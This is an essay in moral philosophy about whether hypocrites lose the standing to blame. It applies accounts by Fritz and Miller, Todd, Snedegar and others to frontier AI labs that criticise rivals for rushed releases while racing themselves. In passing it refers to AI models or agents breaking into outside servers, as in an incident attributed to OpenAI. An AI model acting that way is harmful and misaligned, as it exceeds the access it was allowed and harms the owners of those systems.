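Piovarchy argues that blame makes demands, and that a demand creates a new obligation only if the person making it has the authority to do so. Lab B should have tested its model for six weeks whether or not anyone demanded it, because of the danger to the public. A letter from a lab with authority would also oblige Lab B to answer to that lab. Lab A lacks that authority, so its letter creates no such obligation and is closer to an invalid order than to a violation of Lab B's rights.

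Piovarchy thinks hypocrites lack this authority because they do not accept that other people have it over them. If lab A ignored everyone who complained about its own early release, it cannot claim an authority that it refused to recognise in others. It seems to follow that lab A could have kept its authority, despite the release, by answering those complaints. Piovarchy could say that people resent hypocritical blame so much, even though it is merely void, because the blamer pretends to have authority, as the false warden does.

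Snedegar agrees that blame makes demands but thinks that other philosophers have picked out the wrong one. They usually take it to be a demand to feel remorse, apologise and repent, and Ori Herstein adds that the target of a hypocrite may decline to treat this demand as a reason. Snedegar asks us to compare two replies, which lab B might put like this:

1. "We know we shouldn't have released it, and we are withdrawing it, but not because you of all people have complained."
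2. "We know. We feel terrible about it, and we are withdrawing it now."

In both replies, lab B acts for reasons independent of lab A's demand, but only the first reply *dismisses* the blame. The second would be a good answer even to a critic with a spotless record, so dismissing blame must involve more than refusing to treat it as a reason to act. Snedegar concludes that in the first reply lab B withholds an expression of remorse addressed to lab A, and that this expression is what a blamer without standing has lost the claim to.

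Snedegar explains the loss by comparing remorse with apology. When a man apologises to someone he has wronged, he lets her decide whether to keep holding it against him. Snedegar thinks that an indignant blamer asks for a similar power, even if he is not the victim. If lab A blames lab B, it in effect wants B to show remorse and let A decide whether B counts as a respectable company again. A lab with the same lapse on its record has not earned that position. Snedegar therefore holds that a blamer must be better than the person he blames, though only with respect to the norm in question.

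A blamer's conduct has to be compared with that of the particular person he blames. If lab B releases every model after three days and lab A has done so once, lab A can still blame lab B. A blamer can also regain standing over time. Snedegar admits that at thirteen, given his own behaviour, he could not have blamed his classmates for shoplifting, but he thinks he could blame a friend for it now.

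If lab A had been ashamed of its own release from the start and had answered every critic, it would probably have kept its authority by Piovarchy's standard. On Snedegar's view, lab B could still dismiss the indignant letter. He imagines a colleague who lied yesterday to get out of a tedious job, feels guilty about it, and today angrily rebukes him for telling the same lie. He thinks he could still reply, "Who are you to blame me?" Fritz and Miller disagree, because she is not making an exception of herself. Snedegar concedes that intuitions about such cases are weak and that the two sides may have reached a stalemate.

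Snedegar also describes a blamer who is not a hypocrite. Foolish Frank, a character he adapts from Benjamin Rossi, believes that parents must not gamble with their savings. He sends $25,000 to someone claiming to be a deposed prince, who has promised to repay him with interest, and later that day he rebukes his brother for investing in a friend's business. Frank does not know that he has broken his own rule, because he expects the prince to repay him. Snedegar thinks the brother can still dismiss the rebuke. If so, a lab that sincerely but carelessly believed three days of tests were enough would be no better placed to blame others than a lab that knew they were not.

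All this concerns *hostile* blame, which expresses indignation or resentment. A person who has lost the standing to blame others in this way can usually still point out a mistake or urge someone to do better. Snedegar notes that people often confuse the two. They hear an accusation when a well-meaning vegetarian or climate activist speaks, and they dismiss a demand the speaker never made. Amodei's remark in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it is closer to this gentler criticism. It included Anthropic and did not ask OpenAI for contrition, so on Snedegar's account it contained nothing for OpenAI to dismiss.

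A blamer without standing also keeps some of what others owe him. If lab B's model had broken into lab A's own servers, Snedegar would say that lab B owed lab A an apology, even though lab A lacked the standing to demand one. This makes the loss look rather small for companies. A chief executive can feel ashamed and a company can publish an apology, but a rival seldom cares much about either. It wants the model withdrawn, and the reasons for withdrawing it do not depend on the rival's standing.

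### Sceptics about the loss

Macalester Bell denies that hypocrites lose standing. In her 2013 chapter *The Standing to Blame: A Critique*, she grants that hypocritical blame shows a moral fault, but points out that blame can be appropriate even when the blamer shows other faults. Yaure gives the example of a friend who scolds him for giving up an exercise regimen. The friend may be overbearing, but the scolding also expresses care for his health and may be appropriate. Nobody supposes that lab A would lose its standing to object to lab B's release by being arrogant or petty, so anyone who thinks hypocrisy is different has to say why. Defenders of standing have appealed to the equality of persons or to the blamer's lack of commitment to the norm, although Patrick Todd, who favours the appeal to commitment, suspects that the link between commitment and standing is a basic fact with no deeper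 explanation.

Bell also thinks that hypocritical blame can serve most of blame's purposes, since "we can learn from the morally corrupt". Lab A might be an unusually good teacher, because it has seen what goes wrong after three days of tests. That is a good reason to read the letter, but it doesn't obviously show that lab A has lost nothing, because lab B could learn from the letter and still owe lab A no answer. Bell's argument works best against those who think that blame without standing is always inappropriate, and Fritz and Miller do not hold that view.

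A related worry is that talk of standing makes people more eager to silence those who preach virtue than to reform wrongdoers. Lippert-Rasmussen answers it in *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* by arguing that silence can be hypocritical too. If lab A says nothing about lab B's release because it expects lab B to return the favour, it has no better standing to keep quiet than to complain, and it may even have a duty to speak. But this answer works only when the silence is hypocritical, and a lab may have innocent reasons for staying silent.

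Matt King thinks it is a mistake to use the language of rights here. According to Yaure, King holds that a hypocrite is at most unjustified in blaming, given the balance of reasons, and that the retort redirects his attention to his own fault, which is more pressing. On this view, Lab A should be finding out how its own model slipped through. Upadhyaya (2023), in *The Good and the Wrong of Hypocritical Blaming*, doubts that this can be a complete explanation. A bigot absorbed in a Netflix character's prejudices neglects his own as badly as one who is busy reproaching a neighbour, but only the second is guilty of hypocritical blame. An explanation has to show what is wrong with the combination of blaming others and ignoring one's own fault.

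Upadhyaya's explanation is that people who have done similar wrongs ought to reason about them together, which he calls *mutual deliberation*. In his example, Amy has publicly insulted someone's race and Blake has publicly insulted someone's caste. Blake tells Amy that her insult was demeaning. When she mentions his slur, he says "OK" but insists that she think about what she did and apologise. She answers that he should do the same, and he snaps, "Stop changing the subject!" Admitting his fault does not cure Blake's hypocrisy, because he refuses to discuss it and so the two of them can talk only about what Amy should do.

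Blake and Amy both lose by this. Blake knows from experience how a person comes to say such things and how hard it is to apologise well. Amy would be less defensive if he did not take the high ground, and he might judge her offence more fairly with his own in view. The labs could likewise learn a great deal from honestly comparing who overruled the testers at each launch, what the tests missed, and how to stop it happening again. Lab A prevents that comparison if it publishes a long account of lab B's failure but will not answer questions about its own.

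According to Upadhyaya, the letter is better than silence but still wrong. He compares it with a variation on a case of Shelly Kagan's. A man risks his life to enter a burning building and finds a baby and a caged parrot. He could carry both out, though it would be awkward, but he leaves with only the parrot. He had no duty to go in, and saving the parrot is better than saving nothing, but he has clearly acted wrongly because he could have done much better with little extra effort. Likewise, lab A might have been free to say nothing, but once it decides to write, it should write the letter that puts both releases up for discussion.

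The comparison depends on the extra burden of admitting one's own wrong being small. Upadhyaya allows that a blamer may keep quiet about his own wrong if admitting it would risk prison or social ostracism. Lab A's lawyers would certainly bring up the lawsuits a frank account might attract. Upadhyaya's partial answer is that a wrongdoer often owes an acknowledgement anyway, at least to the victims, which makes the burden of giving one a weaker excuse for silence.

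Upadhyaya's account also gives lab B less to say in its own defence. On Snedegar's view, lab B may refuse to express remorse to lab A. If Upadhyaya is right, it should instead say something like "yes, and what about yours?", which invites lab A to continue the conversation. This reply seems better for safety, because two labs that refuse to answer each other will learn less about either launch.

Upadhyaya does not claim that his explanation is the only correct one, but he finds the notion of "losing standing" elusive. Philosophers, often the same ones, variously describe it as blame's becoming wrong, a loss of entitlement or a loss of authority. He has a point, since the accounts disagree even about a penitent lab A. Piovarchy's later work does little to clarify the notion. *Epistemic hypocrisy and standing to blame* (Piovarchy 2024) uses a commitment account to explain why people who break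 norms about evidence can lose the standing to blame others for similar lapses. Elsewhere, Piovarchy objects to hypocritical blame without analysing standing at all, on the grounds that blame signals which norms a person is committed to and hypocrites make those signals unreliable. Still, this disagreement does not show that there is no such thing as standing, just as disagreement about what a promise is does not show that there are no promises.

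### Standing as evidence about the wrong

Yaure's scepticism is different, because he thinks people are right to ask "Who are you to blame me?" Snedegar thinks the question changes the subject from the wrong to the blamer, but Yaure thinks it continues the conversation about the wrong, and he defends two claims about it.

First, a blamer who violates a condition on standing gives us reason to suspect that the blame is *inaccurate* or *disproportionate*. Blame is accurate if the act was wrong and the person blamed was responsible for it. It is proportionate if the demand that comes with it fits the severity of the wrong, the circumstances and the people affected. Yaure imagines a mother who rebukes her child for taking a year off university to travel, although she did the same at that age. The child may fairly reply that it wasn't wrong then and isn't wrong now. Similarly, lab A's release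 in the spring may show that lab A does not really think three days is too short, or that it expects far more contrition from lab B than it felt itself.

A blamer's record is often easier to check than the wrong itself. Very few outsiders can say how many weeks of testing a model needs, but anyone can look up when lab A tested and released its own. This is why Yaure describes standing as a proxy. He also acknowledges that people can become so absorbed in the proxy that they overlook the wrong.

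His second claim is that if we stipulate that the blame is accurate and proportionate, it is no longer clear what anyone could learn from a challenge to standing. His example for complicity is a getaway driver who reproaches a bank robber for shooting a teller. If she is trying to deny her part in the killing, the robber can correct her by saying that she is as complicit as he is. If she says instead that she shares the guilt and that they both made a terrible mistake, that reply is pointless. The same would hold if lab A had sold lab B the rushed tests and said so in its letter.

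But that driver has owned up, and Yaure concedes that this may mean she is not a hypocrite. His test case for hypocrisy is a passenger who admits that he drives dangerously himself. When the driver takes a corner so fast that the car nearly hits the barrier, the passenger tells him to be more careful. If the driver replies, "You're one to talk!", this does not seem to weaken the demand at all. Yaure concludes from the two claims together that we can do without standing as a separate status, as long as we keep asking about hypocrisy and complicity.

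The example may be persuasive because the passenger is in the car and protecting his own life, which he is entitled to do even if he is a terrible driver himself. If he had heard about the corner a week later and called to object angrily, his blame could be just as accurate and proportionate, but "you're one to talk" would be a much stronger reply.

Yaure's treatment of another case raises a more serious difficulty. A man who habitually berates waiters without remorse is indignant when a friend does it once. Yaure calls the indignation disproportionate because it implies that the single outburst was worse than the habit. But he also allows that other people in the restaurant could rightly have been indignant. If they could rightly have felt the same indignation, it was not disproportionate to the outburst. The man's fault is that he asks more of his friend than of himself, which is a fact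 about him rather than the outburst. Defenders of standing could say that this is what they meant. The objection does not affect Yaure's first claim, but it makes his second look much less secure.

Even if both claims are true, standing would not be quite the same as credibility. They are nearly the same when the question is whether lab A has judged the release correctly. Lab A's conduct is then evidence about its judgement, and that evidence stops mattering once lab B or an independent tester has checked the judgement. But Yaure also discusses a *business condition*, that a blamer should have a stake in the wrong, because otherwise it is none of his business. Suppose lab C has never released a model early but will lose a large contract to lab B if the new model stays on the market. Its stake helps it meet the business condition but is also a reason to doubt its claim that the model is dangerous.

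Who reads the letter also matters. Legislators and the public cannot inspect lab B's tests and have to rely on somebody's word, so for them lab A's record is mainly evidence about whether to believe the letter. Lab B knows how long it tested and already agrees that three days was too short, yet it is the reader most inclined to ask who lab A is to complain. Doubts about credibility do not explain that reaction, because lab B doubts nothing in the letter. Piovarchy and Snedegar can explain it, since on their accounts lab A has lost its claim to have lab B answer to it or show it remorse.

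## Why hypocrisy would remove standing, and whether a racing lab fits the explanation

Macalester Bell asked why hypocrisy should remove a blamer's standing when arrogance does not. Philosophers have given at least four answers. Which one is right matters a great deal for a company that admits its faults, asks for a law against them and keeps building, but hardly matters in a crude case, such as a lab that denounces rushed releases while it plans another.

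### Making an exception of oneself

In *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, Fritz and Miller conclude that a hypocrite is someone who has broken a norm and is disposed to blame others for breaking it, but not himself, without a good reason for the difference. They use the case of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the entrance test for American law schools and find out about each other. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she calls him a hypocrite and asks who he is to blame her. Having cheated isn't enough to make him a hypocrite, because the charge would be much weaker if he were ashamed and blamed himself. Having cheated and never blamed himself isn't enough either. Suppose a woman was once rude to a colleague, shrugged it off and forgot about it, but has since become considerate and would be ashamed if anyone reminded her. She is not a hypocrite if she objects to rudeness now, because she is disposed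 to blame herself for it too.

They argue from this definition to the loss of standing:

1. A person who is hypocritical about a norm is unfairly disposed to blame others, but not himself, for breaking it.
2. In having this disposition, he rejects the impartiality of morality where that norm is concerned.
3. Impartiality follows from the equality of persons, so he rejects their equality too.
4. The equality of persons is what gives him the right to blame others for breaking the norm.
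5. Someone who rejects the ground of a right forfeits the right, unless it is inalienable.
6. So he forfeits the right to blame others for breaking the norm.

The rejection may be implicit, since few hypocrites announce that morality applies to them differently. In support of step 5, Fritz and Miller describe a son who disowns his family and comes back years later for his inheritance. His claim rested on being their son, and he has repudiated that. They defend step 4 by ruling out other grounds for the right to blame. *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame* (Fritz and Miller 2019) points out that the right cannot rest on virtue. In January 2019 a warden in Brooklyn left prisoners without power for a week in freezing weather, and they had every right to be angry with him, whatever they had done themselves. The right cannot rest on a special relationship either, because you may blame a stranger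 who shoves you in the street. The remaining ground is that we are all persons. The argument also answers Bell, because an arrogant man may hold himself to a norm as strictly as he holds anyone else.

R. Jay Wallace had earlier appealed to equality, arguing that everyone has an interest in escaping blame and that the hypocrite gives his own interest more weight than other people's. On Wallace's view, blaming someone commits a person to examining himself. Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, objects that this duty to examine oneself is either too strict or too loose. If every act of blame created it, nearly everyone would be at fault, since people who get annoyed with a friend for forgetting to pick them up from the airport rarely stop to examine themselves. If the duty is looser, a particular hypocrite may not have broken it.

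Fritz and Miller avoid this difficulty but accept an odd consequence. On their view, a mother who scolds one son and spares the other for the same offence also rejects equality, so she too loses her standing. Todd thinks this consequence refutes the view. He imagines the terrorists who attacked Paris and Orlando telling their Western critics, "You were hardly troubled by a similar attack in Turkey." The critics may well be prejudiced, but it would be bizarre if they therefore had no right to condemn a massacre. Todd says they have the right and exercise it unfairly. Fritz and Miller reply that people often blame inconsistently because they are tired, distracted or unaware, and that such people keep their standing. That reply covers critics who paid little attention to the news from Turkey but not those who were prejudiced, and Todd seems to be right that prejudiced critics keep their standing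 too.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's objection concerns people who are too hard on themselves, whom he calls *hypercrites*. Tierney quotes his example in *Hypercrisy and Standing to Self-Blame*. Adrian has stolen $10 from a rich person and blames himself severely, but he expresses only mild disapproval of Beth, who has stolen everything a poor person owned. Adrian treats himself and Beth unequally for no good reason, just as a hypocrite does, yet Beth can hardly dismiss his disapproval for that reason. If Lippert-Rasmussen is right, denying equality cannot be what removes standing.

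A defender could answer that Beth has nothing to complain of, because Adrian's inequality works in her favour, while the hypocrite's works against the person he blames. But that changes the explanation, because standing would then depend on unfairness to the person blamed, and the denial of equality would matter only when it led to that unfairness. Vogt (2024), in *Why the Moral Equality Account of Hypocrisy Does Not Fail After All*, defends the equality account against the hypercrite and two other challenges, one about private blame and the blame of fictional characters, the other about norms that are themselves inegalitarian. Vogt separates the question of why hypocrisy is bad, which several theories can answer, from the question of why it removes standing, which he thinks only the equality account has so far answered well. He may be right about its rivals, but the equality account's own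 answer could still be wrong.

Whether a racing lab keeps its standing depends on whether it has a good reason for treating itself differently from its competitors. Anthropic says it keeps building because others would build anyway. If that excuses Anthropic, it also excuses OpenAI, which has rivals of its own, including Anthropic. A lab that claims the excuse but denies it to its competitors makes an exception of itself. It could point to a relevant difference, for example that it is the most careful developer and the world is safer with it in front. That might be true, but every lab has a motive to believe it about itself.

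### Being committed to the norm

Lippert-Rasmussen's own explanation is that hypocrites lack standing because they are not serious about the norms they invoke. Todd similarly holds that people have standing to blame someone for an act if and only if they are committed to the value the act violates. Being committed means endorsing the value and having at least some motivation to act on it.

Todd supports this with three shopkeepers, each of whom is furious to hear that someone has been stealing from his shop. Simon shoplifts from other people. Sebastian has set out to do so several times, but his car broke down or the store was closed. Samuel, to his regret, has never tried, because he has no vehicle and there are no suitable shops within walking distance. Fritz and Miller count someone as a hypocrite only if he has broken the norm, so on their account only Simon is one. But Simon and Sebastian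 differ only in luck, and Todd finds it implausible that luck could determine how a person stands in relation to morality. All three shopkeepers care about theft only when they are the victims.

This account also easily explains why outright frauds lack standing. Benjamin Rossi argued in *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy* (2018) that some recent writers had misdescribed hypocrisy and so misunderstood its effect on standing. Fritz and Miller report his objection that they cannot explain why every type of hypocrite lacks standing. Tartuffe, the swindler in Molière's play who feigns piety to get ahead, is a difficult example for them. They answer that Tartuffe only pretends to blame people. That answer is unnecessary on a commitment account, because Tartuffe has no commitment to piety. Executives who did not believe their own warnings about AI would be in Tartuffe's position, but those who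 believe the warnings and build it anyway are harder to judge.

Some of them would count as hypocrites under Rossi's later work, *Hypocrisy is Vicious, Value-Expressing Inconsistency*, which describes hypocrisy as an inconsistency that expresses values a person has or claims to have, and that also manifests a vice. The vices he has in mind all involve presenting oneself as better than one is. This applies to a lab that advertises itself as the careful one while building as fast as the rest, but not to a lab that openly says it is building too fast.

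The problem with basing standing on commitment is deciding how much commitment is enough. Fritz and Miller describe Nina, who thinks lying is wrong and feels awful whenever she does it, but keeps lying out of weakness. She clearly has some motivation to be honest. If some motivation is enough, almost any lab that spends money on safety has standing to blame others for neglecting it. If standing requires more, Nina has no standing to blame other liars, even though she condemns her own lies as sincerely as theirs.

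Hypercrites are also a problem here. Tierney imagines a man who, out of self-loathing rather than any particular interest in honesty, punishes himself for the smallest white lie but barely disapproves of other people's serious deceptions. He takes honesty no more seriously than a hypocrite does, yet he seems entitled to his mild disapproval of others. Tierney thinks a complete account must also explain why a hypocrite keeps the standing to blame himself, while a hypercrite arguably loses it.

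### Doing better than the person one blames

Todd (2023) argues in *Let's See You Do Better* that one may criticise someone by a standard only if one is better than they are by that standard. Todd infers this norm from an example in which Dan arrives late to an art class and makes fun of Lucy's feeble drawing of a dragon. "Let's see you do better," she says. Dan ought to withdraw his criticism unless he then draws a splendid dragon himself. Because blame is a kind of criticism, the ban on hypocritical blame is a special case of this norm.

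This is close to Snedegar's view, and Todd likewise denies that feeling guilty helps. He imagines two vegetarians who give in on the same day and order meat. One says how terrible he feels, then attacks the other as a contemptible animal killer. Because he also blames himself, he is not a hypocrite by Fritz and Miller's test. Todd thinks he is still in no position to rage at someone who did exactly what he did.

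Like Snedegar, Todd thinks people can point out a fault in someone even if they are no better themselves. In a film about Thomas Edison, the inventor tells a workman that a spring is too strong, and the workman invites him to make a better one. Edison replies that a man can tell a bad egg without being able to lay one. Todd agrees with Edison, as long as he is only saying that the spring won't work.

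The obvious counterexamples to Todd's norm are critics who could never do the work themselves. If Charlie, a teacher, tells his friend Pavel, a professional kitchen fitter, that the doors he has hung are crooked, it would be absurd for Pavel to reply that Charlie couldn't hang them any straighter. Todd saves his norm by restating Charlie's criticism as a complaint that Pavel passes off amateur work as professional, which Charlie has never done. By the same reasoning, a senator who could not train a chatbot may blame a company for releasing an unsafe one, because she has never told the public that an unsafe product was safe.

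This rescue is a little too easy, because few critics will ever break the norm if they may restate their complaints until they come out better than their targets. A lab that races as hard as its rival can say that its real complaint is about candour, since it at least admits the danger. Todd accepts something like this when he allows that a lapsed vegetarian may resent people who eat meat without even feeling bad about it. The norm also seems to forbid self-criticism, since nobody is better than himself. Todd is inclined to welcome that result, but it would be strange if a company needed permission to admit that it had been careless.

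Todd thinks his two accounts give the same verdicts. He argues that morality requires only what is in our power, so anyone fully committed to not lying does not lie, and a person who breaks a moral norm shows that he lacks genuine commitment to it. But this argument replaces "some motivation" with full compliance, so Nina, who had standing under the first formula, loses it under the second.

### Deserving to be heeded

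Isserow and Klein's *Hypocrisy and Moral Authority* (2017) argues, as Fritz and Miller summarise it, that a mismatch between what someone says and does makes him a hypocrite when it undermines his claim to *moral authority*. Isserow and Klein consider the popular definition of a hypocrite, someone who says one thing and does another, too broad because it includes people who change their minds, or who finish off a chocolate cake after weeks of praising the Atkins diet. Moral authority is a status within a community that depends on deserving esteem and on being able to confer esteem or disesteem on other people. When a moral authority condemns someone, the condemnation itself lowers that person in the community, but a hypocrite's condemnation does not have this effect.

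Fritz and Miller object that losing authority, in Isserow and Klein's sense, is different from losing the right to blame. A campaigner for animal rights who occasionally eats bacon, feels awful and admits it to everybody may have lost that authority, but it is hard to see why she should have lost the right to be angry at others who eat meat. They also point out that a person can lack the right to blame someone even in private, where no community is listening. These are good reasons to distinguish authority from rights, but authority may matter more between companies. Lab B probably does not care what lab A privately feels, but it may care very much whether customers, recruits and officials think less of it after reading lab A's letter.

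Isserow and Klein say their account has the advantage of fitting countries and companies, which people often call hypocritical although it is unclear whether a company can feel resentment. Fritz and Miller answer that a company able to make pronouncements can presumably also hold others responsible and punish them, and so can unfairly exempt itself. If so, a lab's procedures, such as what it does when one of its own teams skips a test, are better evidence of its disposition than its chief executive's feelings.

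### Three norms a lab might invoke

All four accounts concern hypocrisy about a particular norm, and the same lab can be a hypocrite about one norm and not about another. Three norms are plausible candidates in the AI dispute:

- *Pace.* Do not build faster than safety allows.
- *Agreement.* Do not race once others have agreed to stop.
- *Support.* Support rules that bind everyone.

A racing lab is most open to the charge of hypocrisy under the norm of pace. Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless" and says that developers, including his own company, must slow down. That implies Anthropic has been going faster than it should. If he answers that it cannot slow down alone, he has in effect replaced the norm of pace with the norm of agreement, which Anthropic has not broken because no agreement exists. Anthropic plainly complies with the norm of support, at least in public.

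The table shows in which cases a racing lab would keep its standing to blame a rival for breaking one of these norms, assuming the lab is building too fast.

| Account | Pace | Agreement | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Loses standing if it excuses itself on grounds that it denies to rivals; otherwise keeps it | Keeps standing, because it has broken no agreement | Keeps standing as long as it supports the rules |
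| Commitment | Keeps standing if some motivation to slow down is enough; loses it if commitment requires compliance | Keeps standing only if it really would stop | Keeps standing only if it wants the rules even where they hurt it |
| Be better | Has standing only against labs that are more reckless | Would have standing against a lab that broke an agreement it kept itself | Has standing against opponents of the rules, but not against other supporters |
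| Moral authority | Probably loses standing, because it condemns haste and continues to hurry | Keeps standing, because its words and conduct do not yet conflict | Keeps standing unless it quietly works against the rules |

The lab's defenders will prefer the right-hand columns and its critics the left. But the lab cannot choose whichever norm suits it, because its blame has to be about what it actually resents. One way to find out what Anthropic resents is to imagine a rival that backs every law Anthropic backs but releases its models after three days of tests. If Anthropic would not be indignant at this rival, its complaint is about support for legislation. If it would still be indignant, its complaint is about pace, and its own support for legislation does not give it the standing to make that complaint.

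The norm of pace also needs more detail before anyone can apply it. How fast a company can safely build depends on its safeguards, so one lab may break the norm while another with the same release schedule does not. A careful lab can therefore defend its pace by pointing to its safeguards. Outsiders also find it hard to make the comparison that Todd's "be better" norm requires, because they can see when a model came out but not how well its developer understood it.

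### The incidents at Anthropic

Amodei's remarks about the Hugging Face incident help test whether Anthropic exempts itself. He wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the incident as one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, "including at Anthropic".

By Fritz and Miller's standard, Amodei's mention of Anthropic's own incidents counts in his favour, because someone disposed to find fault only in others could have mentioned OpenAI alone. But admitting an incident is not the same as blaming oneself for it. Fritz and Miller take blame to combine a belief that someone did wrong with an attitude such as resentment, or guilt when the wrong is one's own. Amodei shows little resentment or guilt. He describes OpenAI's agents at some length and in alarming terms, and gives Anthropic's incidents half a sentence, yet he treats both more as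 warnings than as offences. The passage suggests that he is even-handed when he isn't blaming anyone, but it can't show how he would assign blame.

A harder test would be a case where Anthropic falls short of something it wants from everybody. For example, its 14-day trial of the speed limit on self-improvement is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants from the law. Anthropic would be making an exception of itself if a rival also waited 14 days and it called that irresponsible, but not if it said that 14 days was a reasonable start for any company until the law required more.

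The words "less severe" matter more on the "be better" account. If Anthropic's incidents were milder because it took better precautions, it has some standing to criticise OpenAI for poor containment of its models. If they were milder by luck, Anthropic may be no better than OpenAI by that standard. Even a real advantage can disappear. Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators put it ahead of OpenAI only until OpenAI made the same promise. After that, neither company could criticise the other over evaluator access unless it gave evaluators fuller access itself.

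Isserow and Klein would ask whether the admission preserves Anthropic's claim to esteem. It might, since people often think better of a company that volunteers bad news. But the campaigner who admits to eating bacon is just as candid, and on Fritz and Miller's reading of the account, her candour does not preserve her claim to esteem.

### Adding to the pressure one complains of

A racing lab also contributes to its rivals' haste. Each new Claude model gives OpenAI a reason to hurry, and Amodei concedes that a company in front speeds everyone up. If Anthropic criticized OpenAI for rushing, OpenAI could therefore use Cohen's other retort, that the critic is involved in the wrong himself.

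Todd argues that "you made me do it" can mean either of two replies. If the pressure left OpenAI no reasonable alternative, then OpenAI is not to blame, and nobody may blame it, including people who have never built a model. If OpenAI had a choice and chose badly, then third parties may blame it, and the only question is whether Anthropic has the standing to do so. The labs usually want to use both replies, but a company that pleads necessity denies that there is anything to blame it for, so it gives up the reply that its critic lacks standing.

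Where the rival did have a choice, Todd thinks the critic's involvement matters only as evidence that the critic lacks commitment. He compares two commanders in a Nazi death camp. Each hears rumours of an escape and orders a soldier called Thomas to watch the fence and raise the alarm. Thomas sees prisoners escaping and could let them go, but he raises the alarm, and the guards catch and execute them. Steffen, a typical commander, cannot blame Thomas for doing what Steffen wanted. Jonas secretly opposes the regime and stays in his post because he can save more people there than by open defiance. He had to send someone, and he chose Thomas because he mistakenly believed Thomas was the most likely to let prisoners go. Jonas can blame Thomas even though he gave the same order as Steffen.

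Anthropic's account of itself resembles the story of Jonas. The company says it takes part in a race it considers dangerous because it believes it can do more good inside than outside. But Jonas does only as much for the regime as he must to keep his position and gains nothing else by it, whereas Anthropic competes to lead and its shareholders have become very rich. The comparison would favour Anthropic only if it put no more pressure on its rivals than its purpose required. A release it needed to stay influential would pass this test, but one meant to win customers in the weeks before a share sale would not. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two kinds of release apart.

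Matt King denies that involvement matters only as evidence. In an example of his that Todd discusses, Charlie takes Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to a restaurant next door to a wonderful ice cream shop. Linus gives in, and Charlie scolds him. King thinks Charlie may have done nothing wrong in choosing the restaurant and still be in a poor position to scold. Todd answers that if the scolding seems out of place, it is because Charlie's choice of restaurant showed too little concern for Linus's diet.

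If Todd is right, Anthropic can keep its standing by showing that it had good reasons to stay in the race and cares about slowing it. On King's view, good reasons may not be enough, and Anthropic could be justified in building and still have to leave it to others to reproach OpenAI for hurrying. That view seems more plausible where the critic has profited from the pressure, because the rival can then say that Anthropic helped cause the problem and made money from it. But the complicity condition applies only to those who have not made amends, so a lab could escape it by making them.

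### What the critic would have done

Some of the labs' critics have never raced, but perhaps only because they couldn't. For example, a start-up founder without the chips to train a frontier model might call the leading labs reckless, and they could reply that he would do the same with their budget. Philosophers call this a charge of *subjunctive hypocrisy* because it concerns what the blamer would do rather than what he has done.

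Todd again finds two possible meanings in the charge. The labs may mean that they know what the founder is like, since he has said he would launch anything that made money. This is a claim about his actual values, and if it is true, he is in Samuel's position and has no standing. Or the labs may mean that anybody in such a market would behave as they do. That claim is not specific to the founder. It suggests that the labs deserve little blame, which concerns their guilt and has no bearing on anyone's standing.

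Isserow (2022), in *Subjunctive Hypocrisy*, thinks these cases should be treated differently. Her example of ordinary hypocrisy is Owen, a serial litterer who blames Olivia for throwing a cigarette end out of a car window. Isserow argues that blame like Owen's compromises a person's standing, but that merely subjunctive hypocrisy, in which the critic would do the same thing but has not done it, does not. On her view, the founder keeps his standing to criticise until he gets his chips and behaves no better.

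The disagreement matters for the norm of agreement, which no lab has yet had a chance to break. Suppose a company calls for a joint slowdown but would defect within a month of signing. Todd's account implies that it already lacks the standing to blame other defectors, while Isserow's implies that it keeps that standing until it defects. Isserow's view is much easier to apply, because outsiders can check what a company has done but can only guess what it would do. But if the company's directors had already decided in private to defect, that decision would be a fact about the company. It would be odd to say that they could rightly be indignant at a rival for carrying out the same plan a week earlier.

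A lab can also face the charge of hypocrisy when it criticizes another lab. When Amodei tells every frontier company to treat the Hugging Face incident as its own, he comes close to conceding that it could have happened at any of them. If a general weakness in current methods caused the incident, Anthropic has a reason to go easy on OpenAI. But if it happened because OpenAI neglected a precaution that Anthropic takes, Anthropic has nothing to concede.

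### Getting standing back

In practice, the accounts disagree most about how a hypocrite can regain standing. For Fritz and Miller, he only has to come to treat himself as he treats others. Jeff could regain his standing even if he had forgotten that he ever cheated, as long as he would now feel guilty if reminded. How recently, often and badly someone broke the norm is only evidence of his dispositions. A man who cheats every week probably doesn't feel guilty about it, but Nina's case shows that he might. Fritz and Miller add that a small fault is easier to repair, because it takes little effort to become disposed to reproach oneself for cheating on a spelling quiz, and perhaps a great deal for a murder.

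To repair its standing, a company would have to change its rules as well as its tone. It could decide in advance how it will respond if one of its models breaks into an outside system, for example by publishing a full account and suspending the training run, and then ask no more of a rival in the same position. On the equality account, this would repair its standing even if it kept building as fast as before, though critics will find that far too easy.

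In his later paper, Todd requires more than self-blame, which may help someone become better but does not make him better. So a lab with a record as bad as its rival's has to improve its conduct before it can blame that rival. Todd's earlier account is more lenient. In his example, Paul left his wife and baby at 25 to travel the world and find himself. At 45, reconciled with them and a devoted father, he is indignant at a young man who has just done the same. Todd thinks Paul regained his standing when he became committed to fidelity. Paul's history still rules out some forms of blame. He can't say he doesn't understand how anyone could do such a thing, because he understands it perfectly well. But he can tell the young man that he was just as selfish and recognises the excuses.

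A reformed lab would presumably have to speak like Paul. It could tell a rival that it once rushed out a model to meet a launch date, and that the reasoning sounded good in the meeting but was wrong, but it could not credibly express astonishment at the rival for doing the same.

Todd distinguishes this moral standing from a person's reputation as a reliable judge, which takes longer to recover. A young film critic who raves about a film that everyone later considers a disaster cannot restore confidence in her taste just by admitting the mistake. The authority that Isserow and Klein describe seems similarly slow to recover. A lab might therefore regain the right to blame its rivals years before anyone paid attention to its criticism.

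Cristina Roadevin, whose proposal Fritz and Miller discuss, thinks people must apologise for their own wrongs before they can demand apologies for similar ones. If Harvey was once unfaithful to Laura and never apologised, he has to do so before he can demand an apology for her affair. Similarly, a lab whose models had broken into other people's systems would have to make amends to those people before it demanded contrition from a competitor. The idea fits complicity especially well. If a lab's releases pushed others to hurry, publishing its safety methods for them to use would be a kind of amends, though an incomplete one while the releases continued.

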